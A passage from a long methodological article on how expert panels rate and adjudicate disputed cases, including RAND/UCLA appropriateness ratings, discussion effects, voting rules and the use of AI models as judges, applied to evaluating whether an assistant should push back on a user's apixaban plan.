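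The choice between the two definitions can change the label. In one of the manual's examples, eight of 12 members give ratings of 1–3 and four give ratings of 7 or 8. The gap from 2.3 to 5.8 is 3.5 points wide, and its middle is 0.95 points from 5, which puts the limit at about 3.78. Because the gap is narrower than the limit, the panel doesn't disagree, and the median of 3 makes the case inappropriate. Under the older definition, at least four members at each end amount to disagreement, so the case is uncertain.

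Fitch and colleagues find the newer measure's results more logical because two-thirds of the members are at the same end of the scale. For disputed cases in a pushback evaluation, the older definition seems safer, because a third of this panel considers the plan sound, and that could be enough under the Bolam test.

The RAND/UCLA method is meant to detect agreement, not produce it, although people often call it a consensus method. That suits disputed cases, because the organizers don't have to pick a side. If they forced a yes-or-no label on the skipped dose, an assistant could lose marks for agreeing with several competent panelists.

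"Uncertain" can hide important differences, though. It covers both a panel whose members all give a 5 and a panel that splits between 2s and 8s. In the manual, a 5 can itself mean either that harms and benefits are about equal or that the member can't judge. A member who can't judge may need another fact about the man, but there may be nothing to fix if the member thinks harms and benefits are about equal. Keeping the original ratings and adding a separate "not enough information" answer would preserve these differences.

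Ortiz de Frutos, Cisneros and colleagues (2025) show how a panel can use an uncertain result to improve its questions. In *Development and validation of a Delphi consensus-based questionnaire for the multidisciplinary management*, they asked 19 clinicians to rate a 15-item questionnaire for patients who might have related inflammatory diseases, such as asthma and eczema. A panel could check criteria for grading an AI assistant in much the same way.

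The clinicians agreed on 13 items in the first round. Their ratings of an item about coughing were uncertain, with disagreement. An item about difficulty swallowing had a high median rating, but the ratings were too spread out to count as agreement. The organizers rewrote both items with more detail, such as when the symptom occurs and how long it lasts, and the clinicians accepted the new versions in the second round. The organizers suspected that the original wording had been too vague. Because the wording changed, the second round doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about the original items.

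The study also used a broader definition of disagreement than the manual it cites. When the median was between 4 and 6, it counted a case as disagreement if a third of the ratings fell at just one end of the scale. Readers therefore cannot tell which rule a panel applied from the name of the RAND/UCLA method alone.

### Whether a second panel would agree

A careful rating method is of limited use if the label depends on which experts happened to take part. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested this by running three panels at once for each of two medical procedures: coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart, and hysterectomy, the removal of the uterus. They chose each panel's nine members by stratified random sampling from a list of experts whom medical societies had nominated. All three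 panels for a procedure rated the same imaginary patients.

| What the panels had to identify | Agreement among panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate coronary revascularization | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Necessary coronary revascularization | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Inappropriate hysterectomy | 70–88% | 0.51 |

"Necessary" is a stricter standard than "appropriate" and means that it would be improper not to offer the procedure. The panels were much more consistent about which patients needed a heart procedure than about which patients should not have one. This matters for pushback evaluations because judging a user mistaken is closer to judging a procedure inappropriate than to judging it necessary.

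The panels were less consistent in identifying inappropriate heart procedures than their 95% agreement suggests. Together with a kappa of 0.52, that figure implies that they called only about 5% of the cases inappropriate. When one panel did so, another would have agreed only a little more than half the time. These estimates are rough and assume that the panels used the category about equally often.

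Fitch and colleagues describe the method's reliability as good for judging the appropriateness of coronary revascularization but less than adequate for hysterectomy, and suggest that the difference is due to stronger evidence on heart treatment. The percentages of agreement fit that explanation, but the kappas for inappropriate use, which correct for chance agreement, are almost identical for the two procedures. The lower percentage agreement on hysterectomy may partly reflect a more even mix of appropriate and inappropriate cases, which makes agreement by chance less likely.

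Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of cases judged inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, presumably meaning that one panel's criteria produced twice the proportion of another's. The proportion judged necessary varied by only 20%. They concluded that the method is "far from perfect" and may be useful for comparing populations, but shouldn't by itself determine an individual patient's care. A test maker who scores an assistant on a single disputed case takes a similar risk in relying on the panel. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), which Shekelle co-authored, has a more favorable conclusion in its title, but it also concerns overuse and underuse rather than single cases.

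The three panels for each procedure also had a similar mix of specialties, so the experiment may understate how much labels depend on who is recruited. Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure tend to give it the highest appropriateness ratings, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors. Panels drawn from a single specialty generally approve a procedure for more kinds of patients than mixed panels do.

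Some labels also depend on one or two ratings. A Spanish panel that rated about 2,000 heart cases in 1996 met again to review 90 apparent inconsistencies, such as approving a procedure for one patient but not for another who seemed to need it more. In most of them, slightly different ratings from one or two members would have changed the label. Organizers can identify such cases by checking whether removing any one member changes the label.

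There is some evidence that the panels' judgments were right as well as repeatable. In 1984, a panel rated carotid endarterectomy, surgery to clear the arteries in the neck, when doctors had only one randomized trial to guide them. Fitch and colleagues report that six more trials, published over the next 14 years, confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 kinds of patient and contradicted none. Those 44 kinds accounted for only about 30% of the operations performed, so the ratings for the rest remained untested.

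## Whether discussion settles a disagreement

Members of a Delphi panel see one another's reasons but never talk. Members of a RAND/UCLA panel rate privately, talk, and then rate privately again. Other panels discuss a disputed case until everyone agrees. The resulting unanimous label is stronger than a split vote only if other experts would reach the same label after their own discussion.

### How a structured discussion works

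Suppose a dentist and a pharmacist disagree about whether the man on apixaban is mistaken to skip only his morning dose. In a structured discussion, each writes down a label and a reason before seeing the other's. The dentist writes "mistaken" and cites the Scottish guidance, while the pharmacist writes "not mistaken" and cites the FDA's text.

The experts then read each other's reasons and the passages that support them, and reply. Each expert labels the case again in private and is free to keep the original label. The organizers record both rounds of labels and why anyone changed their label.

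An unstructured meeting offers few of these protections. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, recorded three sleep technologists discussing disputed cases in person for 106 minutes. Jokes about one another's grading styles sometimes distracted the technologists, and the discussion sometimes favored whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert. Similar problems appeared when the same three met by video.

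The researchers therefore built a website where experts discuss cases in writing under pseudonyms. One expert at a time goes through the disputed cases, sees the others' current labels and any reasons they have given, and labels each case again. Experts must cite at least one rule from the classification guidelines and say how far the case meets that rule's conditions, and they can add a comment. Some early users changed labels without reading the previous arguments, so the site now opens the discussion automatically.

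The person running a meeting can affect the outcome with a single remark. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, divided 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health into four panels. The panels scored applications from the same pool of 25 on a scale from 1 (best) to 9. On one application, the assigned reviewers in two panels started with the same average, 3.0. In one panel, all three reviewers had moved to a 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then said that the concerns were serious and that 4 was "a very high score", meaning a favorable one, and all three changed their scores to 5. In the other panel, the reviewers' final average was still 3.0.

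The chair may have been right that a 4 was too generous, but the scores alone can't show whether the reviewers found the remark convincing or just went along with it.

### Agreement within a group and between groups

Within-group agreement is how often people who discussed a case together give the same label afterward. Between-group agreement is how often people from different discussions do. Suppose one pair of dentists discusses the skipped dose and both label the man mistaken, while another pair discusses it and both label him not mistaken. Within-group agreement is perfect, but the label depends on which pair the organizers recruited. Only between-group agreement shows whether different experts would give the same label.

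One experiment measured both kinds of agreement in reviews of hospital care. Thirteen physicians carried out 741 reviews of 95 patient records. The patients had all suffered a severe problem linked to an abnormal laboratory result, such as kidney failure or a dangerous potassium level. The physicians judged how far medical care had caused the problem and the quality of the care leading up to it. After rating the records separately, they worked in pairs to discuss differences of opinion and clear up factual discrepancies, then rated the records again.

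| What the physicians judged | Whose ratings the researchers compared | Reliability before discussion | Reliability after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether care caused the problem | Partners in the same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Whether care caused the problem | Physicians from different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Overall quality of care | Partners in the same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care | Physicians from different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

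After discussion, partners agreed much more with each other, but agreement between pairs barely improved, and the researchers called the gain in reliability "illusory". Partners agreed more with each other than with outsiders even before they discussed a record, which suggests that they had learned each other's habits while working together.

An organizer would probably average the two partners' ratings. The figures in the table give a rough idea of how closely that average would match another pair's. If w is the reliability within pairs and b is the reliability between pairs, the expected correlation between the averages of two pairs is:

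2b / (1 + w)

For quality of care, the expected correlation is 0.21 before discussion and 0.22 after it. For whether care caused the problem, it is 0.49 before and 0.47 after. Discussion slightly increased b, but it also made the partners' ratings more alike, so the second rating added less information. Averaging the separate ratings of two physicians who had never worked together would do at least as well, with expected correlations of about 0.25 and 0.53. These estimates assume that the spread of ratings was the same throughout. The differences are too small to show that discussion did harm, but they give an organizer little reason to pay for discussion on cases like these.

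Levine, Sugarman and colleagues studied the same subject in anesthesiology. LSU's *References*, a bibliography on peer review, lists their 1998 article as *The effect of group discussion on interrater reliability of structured peer review*. "Interrater reliability" could mean agreement among raters who took part in the same discussion or agreement between raters from different discussions. Only an increase in the second kind would support using discussion to produce reproducible labels.

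In the grant experiment, discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. Among the assigned reviewers within each panel, Krippendorff's alpha rose from an average of 0.090 before discussion to 0.553 after it. Between panels, it fell from 0.231 to 0.095. For example, the four panels' average scores for one application ranged from 2.3 to 3.3 before discussion and from 3.0 to 5.0 after it.

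Pier and colleagues attribute much of this to talk about what the scores mean. They found 71 instances in which reviewers justified their own scores or challenged someone else's. Such talk can give a panel a shared standard, but another panel may settle on a different one.

The fall in agreement between panels is less certain than the rise within them. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, and the increase in the gap between panels was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Each panel also discussed only the half of its applications that it had scored best, which left fewer real differences in quality to detect. Still, an earlier Finnish experiment, which randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications, also found that discussion didn't improve reliability. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review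 discussions* similarly reports that, in earlier studies, agreement rose within groups after discussion but didn't improve between groups and often fell.

### Which disagreements discussion resolved

Schaekermann and colleagues tested their website with 36 sleep technologists in 12 panels of three. Each panel labeled every 30-second segment of one patient's overnight recording as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep. The panels were unanimous on 56% of the 10,349 segments. The other 4,543 went to written discussion, in which each expert had one turn to review them.

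Discussion resolved 2,876 of the disputed segments (63%) and left 1,667 (37%) unresolved, so the panels ended up unanimous on 84% of all segments. The researchers then looked for factors associated with disagreement at each stage:

| Factor | Disagreement at the start | Disagreement left after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members had different levels of experience | More likely | More likely |
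| Panel members came from different places | More likely | More likely |
| Only some members held the main credential | No clear difference | Less likely |
| Members used different frequency filters | More likely | More likely |
| Members scaled the signals differently | More likely | No clear difference |
| The patient had Parkinson's disease | More likely | More likely |
| The patient had Alzheimer's disease | More likely | No clear difference |
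| The patient had sleep apnea | No clear difference | Less likely |
| The brain signal was complex overall | More likely | Less likely |
| The brain signal changed a lot within the segment | No clear difference | More likely |

The cases that cause the most disagreement aren't always the hardest to settle. Experts may overlook a lot in a complex signal, and a colleague can then point out what they missed. A signal that changes halfway through a segment may fit the rules for two stages, and pointing it out again doesn't help. The study didn't test these explanations.

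The strongest predictor of a lasting dispute was whether only some panel members cited a particular feature. If only some cited slow-wave activity, for example, the odds that the segment would remain unresolved were about 170 times higher, after adjusting for the other factors. This is partly circular, because slow waves are the mark of deep sleep. Experts who choose that label will naturally cite them, and those who choose another often won't. The result is better evidence of where the experts disagreed than of why discussion failed, but it still helps organizers identify the rules that need clarifying.

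The findings on the experts' backgrounds are weaker than the thousands of segments suggest, because there were only 12 panels, each with one mix of people. Likewise, only three patients had each condition. The 37% also depends on the procedure. The first expert to review the cases could not respond to the other two, so another round might have settled more disputes, but it might also have led some dissenters to give in.

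More importantly, only one panel labeled each recording. The rise from 56% to 84% is therefore a gain in agreement within a group, the kind that proved misleading in the hospital reviews. The experts said they trusted the final labels more than their original ones, but this doesn't show that another panel would have agreed. Discussion also tended to reduce the share of sleep labeled as REM, a measure that can affect treatment, and without an outside check nobody can tell whether this corrected errors or reflected a shared bias.

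### What majority voting missed in retinal images

An older study shows more clearly how discussion can improve on a vote. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists separately grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. The specialists then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

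After discussion, the specialists graded 210 of the 1,813 usable images as showing moderate or worse disease. A majority vote on their original grades would have missed 25 of these (11.9%). In 22 of the 25, the majority had originally seen no retinopathy. Presumably one specialist had noticed something and persuaded the other two.

Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 images, making it more severe on 97 of them. A retina specialist examined 193 images on which the majority vote of a separate group of three ophthalmologists differed from the consensus, to find out what voting can miss. The most common causes were missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), at 36%, and artifacts such as dust on the lens, at 20%. Experts can often settle such disagreements by pointing to the spot and looking again.

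Other disagreements were about standards. The official definitions didn't always make clear where moderate disease became severe, so the specialists agreed on more precise ones. They had also used different rules for macular edema, a swelling near the center of the retina. Some counted certain deposits within two disc diameters of the center, but under the study's protocol for these images, only deposits within one disc diameter counted. The study used the two-diameter limit for another set of images. A panel could agree unanimously under either rule, but the labels would depend on which rule it used.

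The 88.1% treats the specialists' consensus as the truth, so it measures how closely their vote matched the conclusion they later reached together. The missed microaneurysms are good evidence that discussion corrected real oversights. But Krause and colleagues left comparisons between adjudication groups to future research, so the study doesn't show how often a second panel would have reached the same grades.

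Written reasons may help outsiders learn a panel's standard. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020), three retina specialists independently agreed on 329 of 499 images and discussed the other 170 in writing. One source of disagreement was that newly formed blood vessels were visible only with a dark-red filter switched on. The researchers then gave ten less specialized eye professionals feedback on their mistakes. Those who also read the specialists' discussions understood the correct answers better, and their accuracy on new images improved significantly more for one of four diseases. Because the correct answers came from the same three specialists, the study shows that they could teach their approach but doesn't test whether it was right.

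### When discussion should help

Of the four sources of disagreement, oversight is the easiest to fix through discussion, because a colleague can point out the missed detail. Discussion can also bring out evidence that only one expert knew about, as when the pharmacist learns of the Scottish guidance. When the evidence is unsettled, sharing it may make both experts less certain without getting them to agree on a label, and that is a good outcome.

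Experts can't learn missing facts about the user by discussing the case among themselves. If they agree to assume that a cardiologist ordered the three-day stop, they are agreeing on a guess, and another panel could just as easily assume the opposite. But they can discover through discussion that their disagreement depends on whether a cardiologist ordered the stop.

Discussion also cannot show which of several defensible standards is right. When experts disagree about how firmly the assistant should have objected, they may compromise or one may give way, but a panel with different members could settle on another standard.

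Discussion can also move ratings in one direction for reasons that are hard to interpret. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers separately rated the strength of studies and then discussed them. Their initial overall ratings agreed poorly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16). The consensus rating matched the lowest individual rating in 21 of 27 cases and was one step higher in the other six. The paper presents this as strong evidence that discussion helps reviewers identify problems. That is plausible, because one serious flaw can justify a low rating even if only one reviewer noticed it.

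But reviewers may also become more critical without learning of any flaw. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other in peer* describes an experiment in which researchers showed reviewers scores from fictitious colleagues. The reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered initially high scores 64% of the time but raised initially low ones only 24%. If panels judging users' plans have the same tendency, discussion will produce too many "user mistaken" labels. Organizers can check for this by reading the reasons experts gave for changing their labels.

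Asking for final labels in private also shows how much disagreement remains after discussion. *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* collected anonymous judgments from an average of 49 surgeons and trainees on each of 22 cases. On average, half the reviewers identified a quality problem in each case, and the paper notes that reviews still varied substantially "even after group discussion". If the organizers had asked only whether anyone objected to the chair's summary, they might have recorded a consensus.

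### From images and records to conversations

Experts judging a retinal image or a sleep recording can point to a feature and consult a detailed grading scale. Some disagreements about a conversation are similar, such as whether the user said "three days" or whether the assistant mentioned clots, and discussion should help with those. But experts who disagree about whether a warning was strong enough have nothing comparable to point to.

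Even with images, agreement after discussion depends on the task. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity Using*, a study of wide-angle retinal images, two trainee specialists attended eight consensus meetings. Afterwards, they agreed very well on disease severity, with kappas of about 0.9, but their intraclass correlation was only 0.49 when they measured how much of the retina had lost its blood supply.

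Hospital reviews and grant panels are closer to most pushback evaluations, because their members weigh a written account against a broad standard. In both, discussion failed to improve agreement between groups. But hospital records and grant applications are long enough for reviewers to miss a great deal, while the man's message about apixaban is only a few lines long. Discussion of his message would have fewer oversights to correct, and more of the disagreement would probably come from missing facts and differing standards.

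Some evidence favors discussing text. *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories based on qualitative* reports that discussion improved ratings of qualitative data from a systematic review. But classifying such material is a different task from deciding whether a user's plan was a mistake or whether an assistant should have objected to it, and none of these experiments tested either of those judgments.

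Test makers could check whether discussion settles disagreements by giving the same 40 disputed cases to two panels that discuss them separately. Suppose the panels' majority labels match on 24 cases before discussion. If they match on 34 afterwards, discussion has probably made the labels more reproducible. If they still match on only 24, it hasn't, even if both panels are unanimous on every case.

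## How a split vote becomes a label

When experts still disagree after rating a case, reading one another's reasons and perhaps discussing it, the organizers need a decision rule to turn the votes into a label. Different rules can produce different labels from the same votes, so the organizers should choose the rule, including how it handles ties, before they see any votes.

### Nine ratings under different rules

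Suppose nine experts privately rate the milder apixaban plan, in which the man skips only his morning dose before a simple extraction. On a scale from 1 (clearly unsound) to 9 (clearly sound), they give it 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7 and 8. If the organizers count 1–3 as "mistaken", 4–6 as undecided and 7–9 as "not mistaken", there are five votes for "mistaken", three for "not mistaken" and one undecided.

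| Decision rule | How it works | Label for the nine ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the experts must agree | Mistaken (5 of 9) |
| Supermajority | A larger share must agree, here 75% | None, because seven votes are needed |
| Unanimity | Every expert must agree | None |
| Senior expert's casting decision | One designated expert settles any split | Whatever that expert thinks |
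| Added reader | Two experts label the case, and a third joins if they disagree | Depends on which experts read it |
| Default in the user's favor | The user is "not shown to be mistaken" unless enough experts vote "mistaken" | Not shown to be mistaken, if the threshold is 75% |
| Exclusion | The organizers drop cases without enough agreement | None, and the case leaves the test |

The case is "uncertain" under the RAND/UCLA method because at least three ratings fall at each end of the scale. The method's newer measure of spread gives the same result.

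Five votes are 56% of nine but 63% of eight, so with a 60% threshold, the label would depend on whether the organizers counted the undecided expert. The mean rating of 4.4 would give them a different impression, because it is near the middle of the scale.

With an added reader, the result depends largely on chance. If the organizers drew readers at random from these nine experts and required two matching votes, the same nine opinions would lead them to record "mistaken" about 60% of the time, "not mistaken" 23% and no label 18%.

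May's theorem, from 1952, provides a mathematical argument for simple majority. *Aggregating sets of judgments*, by the philosophers List and Pettit, summarizes the theorem as showing that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must work for any combination of votes, give every vote equal weight, treat the two options alike, and break a tie when one voter moves toward either side.

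Most of the other rules violate one of these conditions. A casting decision gives one expert's vote more weight than the others'. A default in the user's favor treats the two labels differently. Requiring 75% for either label treats all experts equally and both labels equally, but one changed vote usually won't settle an unresolved case.

Giving up a condition can be sensible, because the theorem concerns fairness to voters and options, while a panel mainly aims for an accurate label. If wrongly calling a user mistaken is worse than missing a mistake, the organizers have good reason to require more votes for "mistaken". A specialist may also deserve more weight than a generalist on a question in her own field. Seniority alone is a weaker reason for extra weight, since senior experts also have their own standards and can overlook things.

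### When experts vote on reasons

Panels can vote on the reasons for a label as well as on the label itself. This gives readers more information, but majority votes on related questions can contradict one another. *Five to Four*, an essay on bare majorities in courts, notes that critics sometimes accuse democratic voting of producing incoherent decisions, and suggests that the same objection may apply to appeal courts.

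The standard example comes from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. She is liable only if the contract forbade a certain action and she did it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each point therefore has the support of two judges, but two judges also conclude that she isn't liable. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) includes a table of a similar case, which shows the court's combined view of liability as "Y / N".

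The same thing can happen with the skipped dose. Suppose three experts agree that the man is mistaken only if stopping apixaban is both unnecessary and risky:

| Expert | Is stopping unnecessary? | Is stopping risky? | Is the user mistaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | Yes | No | No |
| Cardiologist | No | Yes | No |
| Pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The dentist thinks the user could safely take his tablet but that missing one dose would do little harm. The cardiologist worries about clots but thinks the risk of bleeding justifies the interruption. Only the pharmacist thinks stopping is both unnecessary and risky. The panel will label the user mistaken if it votes separately on whether stopping is unnecessary and whether it is risky, then draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes directly on whether he is mistaken.

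With more premises, a panel can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees deciding whether to give up a pay raise to fund a safety measure. Each supports the sacrifice only if they believe that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the group could bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so a group that voted only on the premises would have to give up the raise.

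Such contradictions may not be rare. If three experts answered two yes-or-no premises independently, and yes and no were equally likely, their votes would match the pattern in the apixaban table about 9% of the time. Real experts' answers are not independent, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Neither way of voting is always more accurate. Suppose each expert has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, and all their errors are independent:

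| True state of the case | Panel says "mistaken" when voting on premises | Panel says "mistaken" when voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true, so the user is mistaken | 61% | 49% |
| Only one premise is true, so he isn't | 17% | 11% |

Under these assumptions, voting on premises identifies more of the mistaken users but also labels more of the others as mistaken. It also lets organizers put each question to the people who know most about it, for example by asking dentists about bleeding from the socket and cardiologists about clots.

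Other voting procedures share this difficulty with majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure meeting a few modest conditions can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent group judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List about procedures that accept any consistent set of individual judgments, preserve unanimous ones and decide each question only from the votes on that question. When the questions are connected as they are in the contract case, such a procedure can always give a complete and consistent answer only if it follows the same person every time. A panel whose senior expert decides every question will therefore be consistent, but only because it ignores the other members.

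Organizers can avoid the problem by relaxing a condition. They can derive the label from the votes on the premises and skip the vote on the conclusion, or they can record the majority on each premise and leave the label open. The second option seems better when the premises are useful by themselves. For example, it is useful to know that most of the experts consider the interruption unnecessary, and that most consider it risky, even if the panel can't agree that the man was mistaken.

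According to *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018), lawyers have found no clear-cut solution for courts, and expert committees face the same choice. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) propose that judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after considering factors such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and whether the issues are independent. A panel can hold this metavote before it sees any cases. If it waits until members have voted on the cases, those who know which method favors their own conclusion can vote for that method.

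### How far to trust a single adjudicator

A single adjudicator avoids ties and contradictory majorities, but another might choose a different label. Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested this in *Beyond Majority Vote* with AI answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Their experts judged whether the answers contained factual errors, not whether a user was mistaken.

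The researchers divided 541 answers into short sections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers read the sections first, and GPT-5 then looked for errors they might have missed. Medical experts adjudicated 834 sections, mostly ones on which the readers disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. The experts used their training and judgment, while a separate group of fact-checkers looked for published evidence.

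Most sections had one adjudicator of each kind, but some had two:

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with two adjudicators | 114 | 203 |
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Neither found an error | 2 | 19 |
| They disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Percent agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | about 0.15 |

The medical experts agreed on 92 of 114 sections, but their alpha was only about 0.05 because 202 of their 228 individual judgments were "error". Two judgments picked at random from that pool would differ about 20.3% of the time, and the experts' judgments of the same section differed 19.3% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 19.3/20.3. The fact-checkers disagreed more often but gave more varied answers, so chance explains less of their agreement.

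The low alpha at least partly reflects real disagreement between the medical experts. When one expert found no error, the other agreed only 15% of the time (4 of 26 judgments), compared with the 11% expected by chance. A single expert's "no error" was therefore poor evidence of what a colleague would say. But with only 26 such judgments, the result is uncertain, and the confidence interval for alpha runs from −0.12 to 0.27. The adjudicators also saw unusually contentious sections and might have agreed more on a random sample.

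The procedure may also have made "error" more common. Each medical expert first judged a section alone, then read comments from the earlier readers and GPT-5 and could revise the judgment. The experts found an error 65% of the time before reading the comments and 85% of the time afterwards. In 12% of judgments, they had initially said they needed more research, and nearly all of these became "error". The comments may have pointed out real problems, but Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that an incorrect comment could also mislead an expert if it was persuasive.

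The labels also depended on the kind of adjudicator:

| Adjudicators | Error | No error | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 692 | 120 | 22 |
| Fact-checkers | 596 | 172 | 66 |

The two kinds of adjudicator agreed on about 73% of judgments, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.18, measured by a version of kappa for comparing groups. GPT-5 appeared better at finding errors when scored against the fact-checkers' labels (80% found) than against the medical experts' labels (71%). Neither group is obviously the better authority. A fact-checker can find a published source that contradicts a claim, while a doctor may know why the source doesn't apply to a particular patient.

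Cecil and Freedman excluded the split sections when they built each set of reference labels. But a section can split only if at least two people judge it, and 720 sections had a single adjudicator. If the medical experts would have disagreed on those as often as they did on the other 114, about 139 more sections would have split. Excluding known splits can therefore make a dataset look more settled than it is.

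A different weakness of adjudicating only split cases is that it can't catch something every expert missed. GPT-5 flagged 389 sections in which the first readers had not reported an error. The totals imply that medical experts found errors in at least 247 of them, although they had seen GPT-5's comments. Some unanimous cases should therefore be adjudicated too.

### An added reader for 19,000 answers

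The German medical benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) shows how an added reader works on a large scale. Ten physicians judged 19,000 answers from five AI models to 3,800 questions from medical students' flashcards. They could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise. Here too, they judged the AI's answers and not a user's belief.

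All ten physicians were assigned the same 200 questions. For each of the other 3,600, two physicians independently judged the five answers. If any answer lacked a majority, the tenth physician judged all five. Each answer's label was the simple majority of its votes, not counting abstentions.

| Stage, for the 3,600 questions | Answers |
|---|---|
| Total | 18,000 |
| No majority from the first two physicians | 2,770 |
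| Resolved by the tenth physician | 2,537 |
| Still unresolved | 233 |
| Newly tied after the tenth physician voted | 120 |
| Left without consensus | 353 |

Together with 21 answers from the other 200 questions, this left 374 of the 19,000 answers (2.0%) without consensus. The physicians also disagreed on many of the other 98%. The first two had failed to produce a majority on 15.4% of the 18,000 answers, and the tenth physician's single vote settled most of those cases, deciding about 14% of the labels for these questions.

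The 120 new ties are surprising, because a third vote can't create a tie when two physicians already agree. Under the stated rule, a new tie can occur only if the earlier label came from one vote, because the other physician abstained or the rating was missing. The tenth physician saw these answers only because another answer to the same question needed a decision. Some labels in the final dataset probably still come from one physician's vote, and nobody checked them because the other answers to those questions already had majorities. Requiring a minimum number of votes per label would prevent this.

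The flashcards also had standard answers, which the physicians could see for guidance. Experts would probably need a tie-break more often on a question with no standard answer, such as whether to skip one dose of apixaban.

### AI models as adjudicators

An AI model could serve as the added reader or replace the panel, and it would be much cheaper than ten physicians. Philipp and colleagues had nine models judge the same answers. On the 200 questions assigned to every physician, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average kappa of 0.694 with the panel's consensus. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 with the consensus of the other nine.

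Five models judged their own answers. Four of them rated those answers more generously than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B rated its own more harshly. If an assistant and its adjudicator come from the same company, similar leniency could inflate the assistant's score.

The models also rarely abstained from judging an answer. Physicians' typical abstention rate rose from 2.7% to 13.7% as the questions became harder, but seven of the nine models abstained in about 0.5% of cases or fewer, and the two that agreed best with the panel never did. Kappa doesn't measure this problem, because the comparison leaves out abstentions and answers without a consensus. An adjudicator of disputed cases needs to recognize when the facts are insufficient, and these results give little reason to think that the models would.

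*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested a jury of three models, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on 300 cases from South African public hospitals. For each case, a panel of two physicians agreed on a diagnosis and then used it to score an AI system's diagnosis. The panels also scored 30 diagnoses made by the hospitals' own doctors. They gave each one scores from 1 to 5 for the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives and patient safety, and gave most a score for clinical reasoning as well.

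The jury's score was the average of the three models' scores. The models were stricter than the physicians by about 0.9 to 1.3 points on average, but they ranked the diagnoses in a roughly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.68 for the main diagnosis and 0.52 for safety. The researchers then used the physicians' scores to adjust the jury's, which removed the average difference. Organizers who did the same would still need human ratings of at least some cases.

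A second set of physician panels scored 30 of the AI diagnoses to show how well people would do at the same task. Their scores had rank correlations with the first panels' scores of only 0.40 for the main diagnosis and 0.29 for safety. The jury usually matched the first panels' ranking of those 30 cases more closely than the second panels did. But the sample is small, and the confidence interval for the second panels' correlation on the main diagnosis runs from about 0.07 to 0.67.

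The claim that the jury missed fewer serious risks is weaker still. Rouillard and colleagues looked at diagnoses that the first panel considered dangerous and counted how often another judge rated them much safer. The jury did so in 4.2% of cases and the second panels in 16.7%, but the second panels' rate reflects at most two errors. The researchers estimate a 96% probability that the jury's true rate is lower, which makes the comparison look firmer than so few errors can justify.

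The three models tended to make the same mistakes, so their opinions weren't independent. The jury's severe error rate was 4.2%, within the range of its members' rates, which ran from 3.2% for o3 to 7.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In eight cases, at least one model made a severe error. In five of those, at least two models did, so a majority vote would have repeated the error. Adding similar models could make an incorrect label look better supported without making it more accurate.

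Some disagreements with the panel weren't due to errors by the jury. In one case, the physicians had considered the patient's age, which the models hadn't received. In another, the physicians gave a low safety score because they mistakenly thought the AI system had left out tuberculosis, so a jury that matched their score would have been wrong.

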